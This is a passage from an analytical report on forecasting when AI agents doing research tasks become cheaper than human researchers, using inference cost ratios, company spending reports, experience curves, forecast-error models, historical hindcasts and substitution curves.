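The 3% figure depends on the reply's assumption that half the tokens were input and half were output, because the records give only the total. Agents usually reread far more than they write. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the assumption would overstate the cost 2.5-fold if 95% of the tokens were input. However, the reply reports that its estimates were reasonable for a few tasks with known costs.

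Counting only successes, by contrast, lowers the figure, because a model may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. A model at its horizon fails once for every success, so a team pays for both. If failures cost as much as successes, the ratio is 6%, and if they cost five times as much, it is 18%. When the reply included failed runs, costs rose noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but little for most other models.

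The 3% also leaves out review and experiment compute. METR's tasks need no review. If reviewing each attempt costs 10% of the human cost, the ratio at the horizon rises to 26%, and inference accounts for only 6 percentage points of that.

The similar ratio between Chen and colleagues' hourly rates does not confirm the 3%, because it compares hours and not tasks.

The reply's method is closer to what a forecaster needs, because a team pays for what its agents use, not for the limit it sets. Ord's figures are more useful for deciding how high to set that limit. The case for a flat inference cost ratio is fairly good for software tasks that a program can score, but it is untested for most alignment research.

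### Spending more on AI than on wages

In April 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said of his team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). The same month, The Information reported that Uber had used up its AI budget for the year within a few months. These reports seem to contradict a cost ratio of 3%.

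High AI spending per employee doesn't show that AI costs more than a person for the same task, because that spending is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks each employee gives to AI. A researcher at $150 an hour costs about $24,000 a month. An agent that runs day and night at $4 an hour costs about $2,900 a month, so nine of them cost more than the researcher. At the $22 an hour in Wen and colleagues' study, which includes the computing for experiments, two agents cost more than the researcher. Each task could still cost far less than a person would charge for it.

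Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, mentions users with bills above $150,000 a month. That would pay for about 51 agents running continuously at $4 an hour. Catanzaro's remark is harder to interpret because "compute" at Nvidia may include training models, which was already expensive before agents existed.

Cheaper tokens can raise total spending if usage grows enough to outweigh the lower price, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a finding by the consultancy Bain that the cost per token halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%, which implies that spending rose 2.75-fold.

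Uber's later figures separate total spending from unit cost. An August 2026 blog post breaks the company's spending into six terms that multiply together: users, sessions per user, turns per session, requests per turn, tokens per request and price per token. Weekly requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August, mostly because the number of users grew sevenfold, while total spending had been roughly stable since April. To exclude the effect of new models, Uber also tracked a single model. That model's cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak, and its cost per session by 52%.

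These savings came from how Uber used the model. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports that the company limited the length of sessions and stored prompts for an hour instead of five minutes, so that it did not pay to process the same text again after an engineer paused. It also sent smaller tasks to cheaper models, although that cannot explain the savings on the single model. Uber also capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). At $150 an hour, that would pay for ten hours of a researcher's time.

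But a session may not produce a result that reviewers accept, and a shorter session may do less. Rogelberg reports that in May, Uber's chief operating officer said it was very hard to connect the company's AI use to more useful features for customers. Spending per employee shows how much AI a company uses, but a forecaster can't calculate the cost of a task from it without knowing how many tasks reviewers accepted.

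### Why falling prices rarely set the date

If inference costs about 3% of the human price when a model first becomes able to do a task, further price drops matter little. AI becomes cheaper for the task when the model succeeds often enough to justify the cost of review, and a price trend doesn't predict the success rate or the review time.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts. Each attempt costs 3% of the human price for inference and 25% for review, so an accepted result costs 28 times as much as a person's. If a forecaster assumed that this total would fall tenfold a year, they would predict that AI becomes cheaper in about 17 months. But even with free inference, an accepted result would cost 25 times as much as a person's, so AI can't become cheaper unless the agent fails less often or review becomes quicker.

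Even near the break-even point, the price of inference has little effect. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task with two hours of review, the agent breaks even at a horizon of about 4.3 hours. Making inference ten times cheaper lowers this to 4.0 hours, which brings the break-even date forward by about 13 days if horizons double every 131 days. Cutting review from two hours to one instead lowers it to 2.9 hours and brings the date forward by about 73 days.

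### When the price trend matters

The price of inference matters more when checking is free, because a team can keep retrying until a program accepts the result. If inference for each attempt falls from 3% to 0.3% of the human cost, the agent can make 333 attempts per success, instead of 33, before it costs more than a human. With horizons doubling every 131 days, this tenfold price drop brings the break-even date forward by about three months if the failure rate is constant, and by about 14 months if success follows the Bradley–Terry curve. Both estimates assume that the scoring program almost never accepts a bad result.

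The choice of trend also matters when the first model able to do a task is expensive. If Ord's figure for o3 were right, the model would have cost about 2.9 times as much as a person at its full horizon. If prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the model would become cheaper than a person within about six to eight months. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, it would take about two years. Responding to a related argument by Ord, Epoch AI similarly argued that high inference costs may not last because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

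The fee can make up most of the cost of bulk work. For example, a fivefold fall in price would save $18,000 of the estimated $22,500 for the 7,500 Petri audits that compared ways of filtering training data.

However, prices may not keep falling. Axios reports that Anthropic changed its pricing in response to a surge in demand. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity, so each unit of computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. If demand for agents grows faster than the capacity to run them, developers can charge more even as their costs fall.

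The cost of experiments follows a different trend from the cost of inference. In Chen and colleagues' largest runs, processors cost about $48,000 and inference about $8,000. If inference became ten times cheaper in a year and processors 30% cheaper, the total would fall from $56,000 to $34,400, a factor of 1.6. Cheaper processors would also cut the cost of human researchers' experiments by the same proportion, so they would help agents catch up on cost only where agents run more experiments than people do.

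## Fitting an experience curve and reading a crossing date from it

The experience curve relates the cost of a unit to everything produced so far:

log(cost) = constant + *w* × log(cumulative production)

The exponent *w* is negative when costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^*w*. The learning rate is the fraction by which a doubling cuts the cost, so it equals 1 − 2^*w*. Lafond and colleagues estimated *w* at −0.38 for solar modules. Since 2^−0.38 is about 0.77, the learning rate is 23%. At that rate, a product that cost $100 when cumulative production was 1,000 units would cost $77 at 2,000 and $59 at 4,000. The B-17's learning rate of 27.9% corresponds to a *w* of −0.47.

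The curve measures the distance to a crossing in doublings of cumulative production, not years. Suppose AI costs three times as much as a person per accepted result, and the person's cost stays the same. At a learning rate of 23%, the two costs become equal after a little over four doublings. That takes about two years if production doubles every six months, and about four if it doubles every year.

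### Fitting yearly changes

The obvious way to find *w* is to plot the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative production and draw the best straight line. Lafond and colleagues fit the yearly changes instead. If *X* is a year's change in log cumulative production and *Y* is the same year's change in log cost, then

*Y* = *w* × *X* + noise

and the best estimate of *w* is the sum of *X* × *Y* over all years, divided by the sum of *X*².

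Suppose the total number of tasks done rises from 100 to 200, 400 and then 600 over three years, while the cost per task falls from $100 to $74, $67 and then $58. The values of *X* are 0.69, 0.69 and 0.41, and those of *Y* are −0.30, −0.10 and −0.14. The formula gives a *w* of −0.30, or a learning rate of 19%.

A line fitted to cost levels can mislead because it treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage has pushed today's cost 30% above the line, the forecast for next year drops back to the line. A forecast based on yearly changes in cost starts from today's cost and assumes that the shock lasts, which fits technology costs better.

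The other problem is that any two quantities with steady trends lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other, even if they are unrelated. Lafond and colleagues found statistical warning signs of this in about half of their technologies. They admit that using yearly changes doesn't fully solve the problem, because cumulative production grows so smoothly that its yearly changes are nearly constant.

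### Why the two laws give the same forecast

That smoothness also explains why experience curves and yearly trends usually agree. Suppose log cumulative production grows by a constant *r* each year, so that after *t* years it has risen by *r* × *t*. Putting this into the experience curve gives

log(cost) = constant + *w* × *r* × *t*

This is an exponential trend whose drift, the average yearly change in log cost, is *w* × *r*. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the result is called Sahal's identity. For solar modules, *w* is −0.38 and *r* is 0.318, so the predicted drift is −0.121. Lafond and colleagues measured the same drift directly from prices.

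An industry's production fluctuates from year to year, but its cumulative production grows more steadily. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.26 for production but only 0.04 for cumulative production. Past data therefore rarely show whether cost depends on production or simply on time.

The yearly trend and the experience curve give different forecasts when growth slows. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, solar and wind can't keep growing at their present rate because they would be supplying all the world's useful energy by about 2036. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 on the yearly trend, and $12 to $15 on the experience curve with growth slowing as it does in plausible plans for cutting emissions.

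The same applies to AI because its use has grown roughly exponentially. In Bain's figures, mentioned earlier, companies used 5.5 times as many tokens after a year, while the cost per token halved. If cumulative use grew at the same pace, *w* is −0.41 and the learning rate is 25%. With growth unchanged, the cost would halve again next year under both laws. If cumulative use only doubled each year, the cost would still halve annually under the yearly trend but fall by only 25% a year under the experience curve. After three years, the experience-curve forecast would be 3.4 times as high as the yearly-trend forecast.

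A forecaster who expects AI use to keep growing as it has can use the yearly trend in cost and skip the production data. The experience curve is useful for estimating what would happen if investment in AI slowed, or if a team deliberately gave agents more work. Those estimates hold only if production causes the fall in cost, and data from a period of smooth growth can't show whether it does.

### How the error grows

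A forecast also needs an error band. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat log cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it moves by the average amount plus a random shock. The variance of the forecast error in log cost is then

*K*² × (*t* + *t*² / *m*)

Here *K* is the volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly changes), *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the data.

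The first term, *t*, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance *K*², so the variances add up. This error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift.

The second term, *t*² / *m*, comes from not knowing the drift. The estimate of the drift is an average of *m* yearly changes, so it has a variance of *K*² / *m*. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large. The two terms are equal when *t* equals *m*. When the forecast covers more years than the data, uncertainty about the drift is the larger source of error.

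For an experience curve, the second term becomes the square of the total future increase in log cumulative production, divided by the sum of the squares of its past yearly increases. If production grows at a constant rate, this is again *t*² / *m*. If future growth is half as fast as past growth, the term is a quarter as large, because any error in *w* is multiplied by half as much growth and then squared. But the formula assumes that the forecaster knows future production, so a real forecast has a further error that neither term includes.

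Shocks also tend to persist: a year in which costs fall unusually slowly is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a parameter θ, the fraction of each year's shock that carries over into the next year's change. The bracket in the formula becomes

[−2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²) × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)] / (1 + θ²)

When *t* and *m* are large, this is roughly (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²) times the original bracket. Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it best matched the errors in their test forecasts. That value makes the variance about 1.9 times as large. Estimates for individual technologies averaged much lower, at about 0.25. Lafond and colleagues later used 0.19, which makes the variance only about 1.37 times as large.

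The table shows how this affects a 95% band when *K* is 0.15, as it is for solar modules. An entry of 2 means the cost could be anywhere from half to twice the central forecast.

| Years ahead | 33 yearly changes, θ = 0 | 33 yearly changes, θ = 0.63 | 5 yearly changes, θ = 0 | 5 yearly changes, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
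| 20 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 19 | 47 |

These figures treat *K* as known. In practice a forecaster estimates it from the same few data points, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, by (*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3). This factor is only about 1.07 with 33 yearly changes, but it is 2 with five and 3 with four. With three, the expected squared error is infinite.

### The probability that one technology is cheaper

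Two technologies with uncertain costs don't have a single crossing date. Farmer and Lafond instead calculate the probability that one is cheaper than the other in a given year. Call them A and B. The expected gap in log cost after *t* years is

gap = log(B's cost today / A's cost today) + *t* × (B's drift − A's drift)

and the variance of the gap is the corrected bracket above multiplied by (*K*_A² + *K*_B²). The probability that A is cheaper is

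½ × [1 + erf(gap / (√2 × standard deviation of the gap))]

where erf is the error function, a standard way of writing areas under the bell curve. When the expected gap is zero, the probability is exactly 50%. That date is the median crossing, and it depends only on today's costs and the two drifts. Volatility determines how quickly the probability rises on either side of it.

In Farmer and Lafond's example, A is the solar module. Its price fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. They used 33 yearly changes, which gave a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. B is an imaginary rival that costs a third as much in 2013 and, like coal, has no long-term price trend. The gap between them is log 3, or 1.10, and it closes at 0.10 a year, so the median crossing comes after 11 years, in 2024.

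The probability that solar is cheaper than its rival rises slowly. If the rival's price stays constant, the formula gives a probability of 10% after five years, 50% after 11, 78% after 20 and 89% after 30. If the rival's price is as volatile as solar's, the probability is 18% after five years and 71% after 20. Quoting only 2024 as the crossing date would leave out an uncertainty of several decades.

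With little data, the probability levels off well below 100%. If Farmer and Lafond had used only five yearly changes with the same drift and volatility, their estimated chance of solar being cheaper would never have risen above about 87%, however far ahead they looked. The remaining 13% is the chance that the true drift is zero or upward and the five years of falling prices were luck.

Applying the formula to AI and human researchers requires two changes. First, it must allow for growth in the rival's cost, because researchers' pay may rise. If the rival's cost in the solar example had risen by 3% a year, the median crossing would have come after about eight and a half years instead of 11. Second, it must drop the assumption that shocks to the two costs are independent, because people review AI work and a rise in their pay raises both costs. Shared shocks partly cancel in the gap between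 the two costs, so ignoring them makes the band too wide.

### What solar prices did next

A third of the 2013 price is $0.27 per watt. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost of a module at about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. Solar had become cheaper than the imaginary rival by 2023, at least a year before the median date. The central forecast for 2023 was $0.30, so the error was small.

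Prices then fell much further. In late July 2026 the benchmark export price of a common type of Chinese module was $0.109, according to pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). Assuming about 40% inflation since 2013, that is about $0.08 in 2013 dollars, compared with a central forecast of $0.22 for 2026. The forecast's 95% band ran from $0.04 to $1.21, and the formula gave about a one-in-nine chance of a price this low.

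The forecast was right about the direction and nearly right about the crossing date, but by 2026 its central price was almost three times too high. The actual price stayed inside the forecast band, but this is a weak test because the band ranged from a 95% fall to a 48% rise. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The comparison also mixes different prices, since the forecast was for an average selling price and the 2026 figure is an export price before shipping and tariffs. Part of the latest fall came from a glut in which Chinese manufacturers sold modules at or below cost. Short-term swings are also large. The export price rose by more than 30% in about five weeks, to $0.115 in January 2026, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). When two costs are close, swings like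 that can reverse a crossing, and the formula gives the chance of being cheaper in a particular year, not of staying cheaper.

Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), the standard long series, joins one source up to 2003, a second for 2004 to 2009 and European market prices from 2010. A fit to yearly changes would treat any mismatch at the joins as a real change in price. AI price series have more joins because they move from one model and provider to another every few months.

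### What to count as production

Solar production has an obvious unit, the watt of capacity. For AI, a forecaster could count tokens served, compute used for training or tasks completed, and the learning rate depends on which one they choose.

Zhu estimates that the price of a given capability falls by about 40% a year. If cumulative tokens grow 5.5-fold a year, this implies a learning rate of 19%. If the forecaster instead uses Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6-fold growth in the world's computing capacity, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the rate is 31%. For a type of alignment task whose cumulative total doubles each year, it is 40%. By Sahal's identity, all three forecast the same 40% yearly fall as long as these growth rates hold, so the choice of measure matters only when growth changes. Applying a learning rate from one measure to another's growth would give the wrong answer even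 without a slowdown.

The best measure of experience depends on why costs fall. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment for making hydrogen, criticises the standard curve for using cumulative deployment as a stand-in for many causes. It separates learning that spreads worldwide from learning that stays local. A forecaster should count the whole industry's training compute for savings that come from better models, and an alignment team's accepted results for savings that come from that team's own practice. Tokens are the weakest measure for either purpose, because an agent that wastes tokens would appear to gain experience faster.

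Forecasters also have to estimate output from before the records began. Lafond and colleagues divide the first recorded year's output by its growth rate. For milk, whose production grew by about 0.8% a year, this adds about 125 times the first recorded year's output. For token use growing 5.5-fold a year, it adds less than a quarter of the first year's total, so AI forecasters can mostly ignore this problem.

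### Too few years of prices

When the volatility is estimated, the error formula gives a finite expected squared error only with at least four yearly changes, or five years of prices. The prices that Gundlach and colleagues collected cover 19 months, and the usable costs of agents doing alignment research come from two studies four months apart.

Monthly prices don't solve this, because the prices in between cancel when the changes are averaged, leaving only the first and last. Two years of monthly data contain 24 changes, but the estimated drift is still the total fall divided by two years, and *m* in the formula is still 2. Monthly data improve the estimate of volatility, although a few large model releases can dominate it.

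Another option is to estimate the volatility, *K*, from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic, with *K* roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. A fall of 40% a year is a drift of −0.51, which implies a volatility of about 0.41, nearly three times that of solar. The 5.3-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured on science questions is a drift of −1.67. That is about twice as fast as DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data, so the relationship gives little guidance there.

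### Prices that differ from costs

Wright's law describes the cost of production, but most AI data are prices. Lafond and colleagues warn that using prices biases the estimate whenever prices and costs change at different rates. A subsidy therefore biases the slope only if it changes as a share of cost. If a developer always charges half of its cost, the slope is the same. But suppose one doubling of production lowers a developer's cost from $10 to $8, and the developer cuts its price from $10 to $5 to win customers. The data would show a learning rate of 50% when the true rate is 20%, and the price would rise when the subsidy ended.

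An alignment team pays the subsidised price, so a crossing based on that price is real for the team but may not outlast the subsidy. A forecaster should extrapolate only the part of the price decline that comes from lower costs, and the prices of open-weight models are the better guide to that part.

### A product that keeps changing

Boeing made the B-17 more cheaply as it built more of them, but AI gets cheaper mainly when new models replace old ones. A curve fitted to one model would show almost no learning, so the forecaster has to define the product as a fixed capability or, better, a fixed kind of accepted result.

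Farmer and Lafond had the same difficulty with older products. A kilowatt-hour of electricity does not change from one decade to the next, but television sets improved so much that their price alone understates the progress. The method therefore works best where the unit stays constant, and an alignment evaluation that has to become harder each year is more like a television set. *The structure of technological learning* also discusses whether learning from one variant of a technology applies to others. Much of what a team learns about instructing one model may carry over to the next, but the team's list of that model's typical mistakes may not.

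Forecasters also can't fit a curve until some model produces an accepted result. The first few points may then fall very steeply as the success rate rises from 1% to 50%. A forecaster who extends that slope assumes progress that can't continue, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

### Costs that fall at different speeds

A single curve fits badly when one part of the cost falls and another doesn't. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, while the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar modules and their installation have both become about 12% cheaper a year, and Baumgärtner and Farmer don't forecast that the cost of solar power will level off.

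Human review could play the same role for AI as installation does for wind. Suppose an accepted result costs $100, of which $90 is inference and $10 is review. If inference becomes five times cheaper each year and review stays the same, the total falls to $28 after one year and $13.60 after two. A forecaster who fitted a single trend to those totals would expect a cost of about $5 after three years, but the actual cost would be $10.70, and it would never fall below the $10 spent on review.

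*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies learning rates only to the parts of a fusion plant that should get cheaper as more are built, such as magnets, and treats each rate as uncertain. The equivalent for alignment research is to forecast the costs of inference, experiment compute and review separately, divide their sum by the expected success rate, and compare the result with the human cost. Only inference has anything like a usable price history, so a forecaster has to start on review costs by recording how long review takes.

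## How experience-curve forecasts have done on past technologies

Researchers have run three large tests of these methods on past data, moving the starting date forward a year at a time to get as many forecasts as possible from each record.

### Which rule forecast best

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the yearly trend close behind. Another rule, based only on economies of scale, predicted cost from the current year's production. It did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters too.

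A rule that used both cumulative production and time fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their ranking. The data records for AI are even shorter than those they tested, so adding variables to an AI forecast would probably make it worse.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

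Farmer and Lafond tested only the yearly trend, on 53 technologies. They fitted the trend to six years of prices (five yearly changes) at a time and forecast prices up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts but far fewer independent tests, because the forecasts overlap and technologies with long records supply many more of them than those with short ones. To allow for this, they simulated many datasets with the same number of technologies and the same record lengths, then checked whether the real errors were similar to the simulated ones.

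Lafond and colleagues repeated the test on 51 of these products and technologies, this time comparing the yearly trend with Wright's law. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The two methods also tended to fail together. When one forecast was much too high, the other usually was too, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

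### How large the errors were

Farmer and Lafond report that their method works well, by which they mean that it correctly predicted the size of its own errors, not that the errors were small. A method that gives a range from a third to three times the central forecast works well in this sense if the right proportion of actual costs fall inside the range.

The match is partly by design, because θ in the error formula was chosen to fit the observed errors. That makes the test less independent, but a single value of θ fitted all 20 forecast lengths.

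The table applies their formula to four technologies in their data, with each forecast based on six years of prices. The typical error is one standard deviation, so about a third of forecasts would miss by more. An error of 2 means the real cost is twice or half the forecast.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Forecast fall over 5 years | Typical error at 5 years | Forecast fall over 10 years | Typical error at 10 years |
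|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 1.2-fold | 1.2 | 1.3-fold | 1.4 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 1.6-fold | 1.8 | 2.7-fold | 2.9 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 9.5-fold | 4.6 | 90-fold | 15 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 67-fold | 29 | 4,400-fold | 370 |

The ten-year forecast for memory chips is a 90-fold fall in cost, but a typical error in either direction would make the actual fall 6-fold or 1,350-fold. For beer and solar modules, the typical error is slightly larger than the forecast fall.

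The errors seem less serious when expressed as years of progress. For forecasts made five years ahead, the typical error equals 3.4 years of progress for memory chips, 4 for DNA sequencing and about 6 for solar modules. A fast-improving technology's price in a given year is therefore much harder to forecast than a slow one's, but the date it reaches a given price is not necessarily harder to forecast.

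Forecasts are more accurate when they use a longer record. With 16 yearly changes instead of five, the typical ten-year error for memory chips would fall from 15 to about 8. Farmer and Lafond found that real errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts when they used more history. They also found that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast beyond about 11 years, although they had much less data at that range.

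### The technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear power, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. The cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled.

This selection used each technology's whole record, including years that the hindcasts treated as unknown. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear power would be excluded. The published errors therefore come from technologies that later improved, but someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know whether it will improve.

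In this sample, one technology in five had no reliable downward trend. The real proportion may be higher, because most of the data came from published experience curves, and researchers have little reason to publish a curve for a product that never got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias for this reason. The sample is also narrow, because about three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals.

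A flat price isn't hard to forecast. Nagy and colleagues kept cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond dropped, and its forecast errors were among the smallest. Trends that reverse cause larger errors. For example, the cost of building coal plants in the United States fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980.

Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer has added to the price of coal and nuclear power. The cost of alignment evaluations could rise in the same way if reviewers demand more realistic tests each year.

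### Faster technologies were also more erratic

Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to volatility and speed of improvement, which accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies (R² = 0.87). They knew of no reason to expect this pattern in advance, but suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that investors in technology face a trade-off between risk and return.

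Only five of the 53 technologies became more than 12% cheaper a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The upper part of the line depends entirely on these five, and it fits some of them poorly. The line implies a volatility of 0.40 for transistors, but Farmer and Lafond measured 0.24. For DNA sequencing, it implies 0.66, but the measured value is 0.83.

The price of a given AI score on science questions has been falling faster than anything in this sample, so applying the line to AI is an extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same data, using logarithms of both quantities. For a technology that improves as fast as solar, the line and the curve both give a volatility of about 0.10. For AI prices, the line gives 1.29 and the curve 0.73, and the old data can't show which is closer. Even if the forecaster knew the true trend, the 95%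 band one year ahead would be a factor of about 12 either way with the line and about 4 with the curve.

### Models against experts

Many forecasts about AI come from experts' judgment rather than cost data. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches by comparing forecasts made at various past dates with actual costs in 2019. It covered six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*).

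The models forecast costs better than the experts did. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. For 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which suggests that the experts were still overconfident.

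Both approaches gave central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues warn against generalising, because the test covers at most ten years and a few related technologies. New policies lowered the cost of several of these technologies at the same time, so the six results are far from independent.

Batteries are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* draws on a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many published cost projections for solar power and batteries are still too high.

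Experts have also underestimated future costs. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. So moving an expert's date for AI earlier won't always make it more accurate.

Where no cost data exist, experts may be more useful if they answer a different question: how complex each component of a technology is and how much it has to be customised for each site. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2024), Sievert and colleagues convert experts' ratings of these two features into a range of learning rates, using data on older technologies. When they checked the method on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

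Three technologies with known outcomes are not a demanding test, and wide ranges overlap with the truth more easily. But the idea suits alignment work that nobody has yet costed, such as deciding what to study. Researchers know far more about how much each such task varies from one project to the next than about its price in 2030, so they could rate that variation. Converting the ratings into learning rates would require a set of older AI tasks with known costs, which is still missing.

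### When the trend changes speed

Experience curves also miss changes in the learning rate. In 2015, Berkeley Lab surveyed experts on the future cost of wind power, and most underestimated how quickly it would fall. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that the learning rate for onshore wind then averaged 35% to 46% over five years, two to four times its long-term level. A curve fitted to the earlier data would also have underestimated the fall in cost.

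Space launch shows that an experience curve can fit past costs closely and still forecast poorly. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that launch costs follow Wright's law almost perfectly, but a statistical test suggests that learning sped up around 2010. A curve fitted in 2009 would therefore have matched the earlier data very well but forecast costs that were too high. The paper projects a fall from about $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040, assuming that the faster learning continues.

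The hindcasts include some changes of this kind, so the error formula partly allows for them, but it doesn't allow for uncertainty about what to count as experience. *The structure of technological learning* found that projections for electrolysers with the same learning rate differed materially depending on whether learning was assumed to spread between regions and between versions of the technology.

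### Whether production causes costs to fall

None of the three hindcasts shows that making more of something makes it cheaper, because cheaper products also sell more, and costs may fall for reasons unrelated to how much is produced, such as advances in other industries.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried to separate these effects using data on American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, so low costs did little to raise demand. Production also rose steeply and then fell, so experience did not grow as steadily as it usually does. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

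They estimated how much of the fall in costs came from experience with each product and how much came simply with time. They did this for three sets of data:

| Data | Share of the fall explained by time | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% | 16% | 14% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 products, at two dates each | 60% | 7% | 4% |
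| Contract prices by branch of the armed forces | 54% | 12% | 7% |

Experience explains most of the rest. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time mattered in roughly similar proportions. An ordinary experience curve ignores time, so it would have overstated the effect of extra production, slightly for labour and by almost a factor of two for unit costs and contract prices.

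Individual products differ widely from the average, and some of the evidence is fragile. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let each branch of the armed forces have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out their main result. The evidence from labour data was more robust. Mishina's study of the B-17 had concluded that cumulative production was not the source of the savings, because productivity stopped improving when the plant scaled down, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find this pattern across their larger sample.

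Productivity may depend on pressure as well as practice. The economist Ethan Ilzetzki used shifts in military strategy to study how wartime aircraft plants responded to sudden increases in orders. Productivity rose mainly in plants that were already short of capacity, which improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". If this applies to research, teams with overloaded reviewers might be more likely than teams with spare time to find faster ways to check agents' work.

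For AI, the split between experience and time matters most if growth slows. Suppose a cost has been falling by 40% a year, and then annual growth in the log of cumulative use halves. The cost would still fall by 40% a year if time alone drives it, by about 23% if experience alone does, and by about 32% with the even split that the wartime data suggest. Military equipment is a distant comparison for software, but no similar natural experiment exists for AI.

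## Fitting a substitution curve

A substitution curve needs no prices. The forecaster measures AI's share of some kind of work at two or more dates and extends the trend. Fisher and Pry worked with the odds of the new method, which are its share divided by the old method's share. At a share of 20%, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In their model the odds grow by the same factor every year:

*f* / (1 − *f*) = e^(*k* × (*t* − *t*_h))

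Here *f* is the new method's share, *t*_h is the date when it reaches half, and *k* is the growth rate of the odds. The logarithm of the odds rises linearly with slope *k*, so two measurements are enough to draw the line.

The odds are 1/9 at a share of 10% and 9 at a share of 90%. This 81-fold growth takes 4.39/*k* years, because the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39. The 10.5 years for basic oxygen steelmaking give a *k* of 0.42. The fastest of the 17 substitutions, detergent replacing soap in Japan, took 8.25 years, which gives a *k* of 0.53.

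### Two measurements from one laboratory

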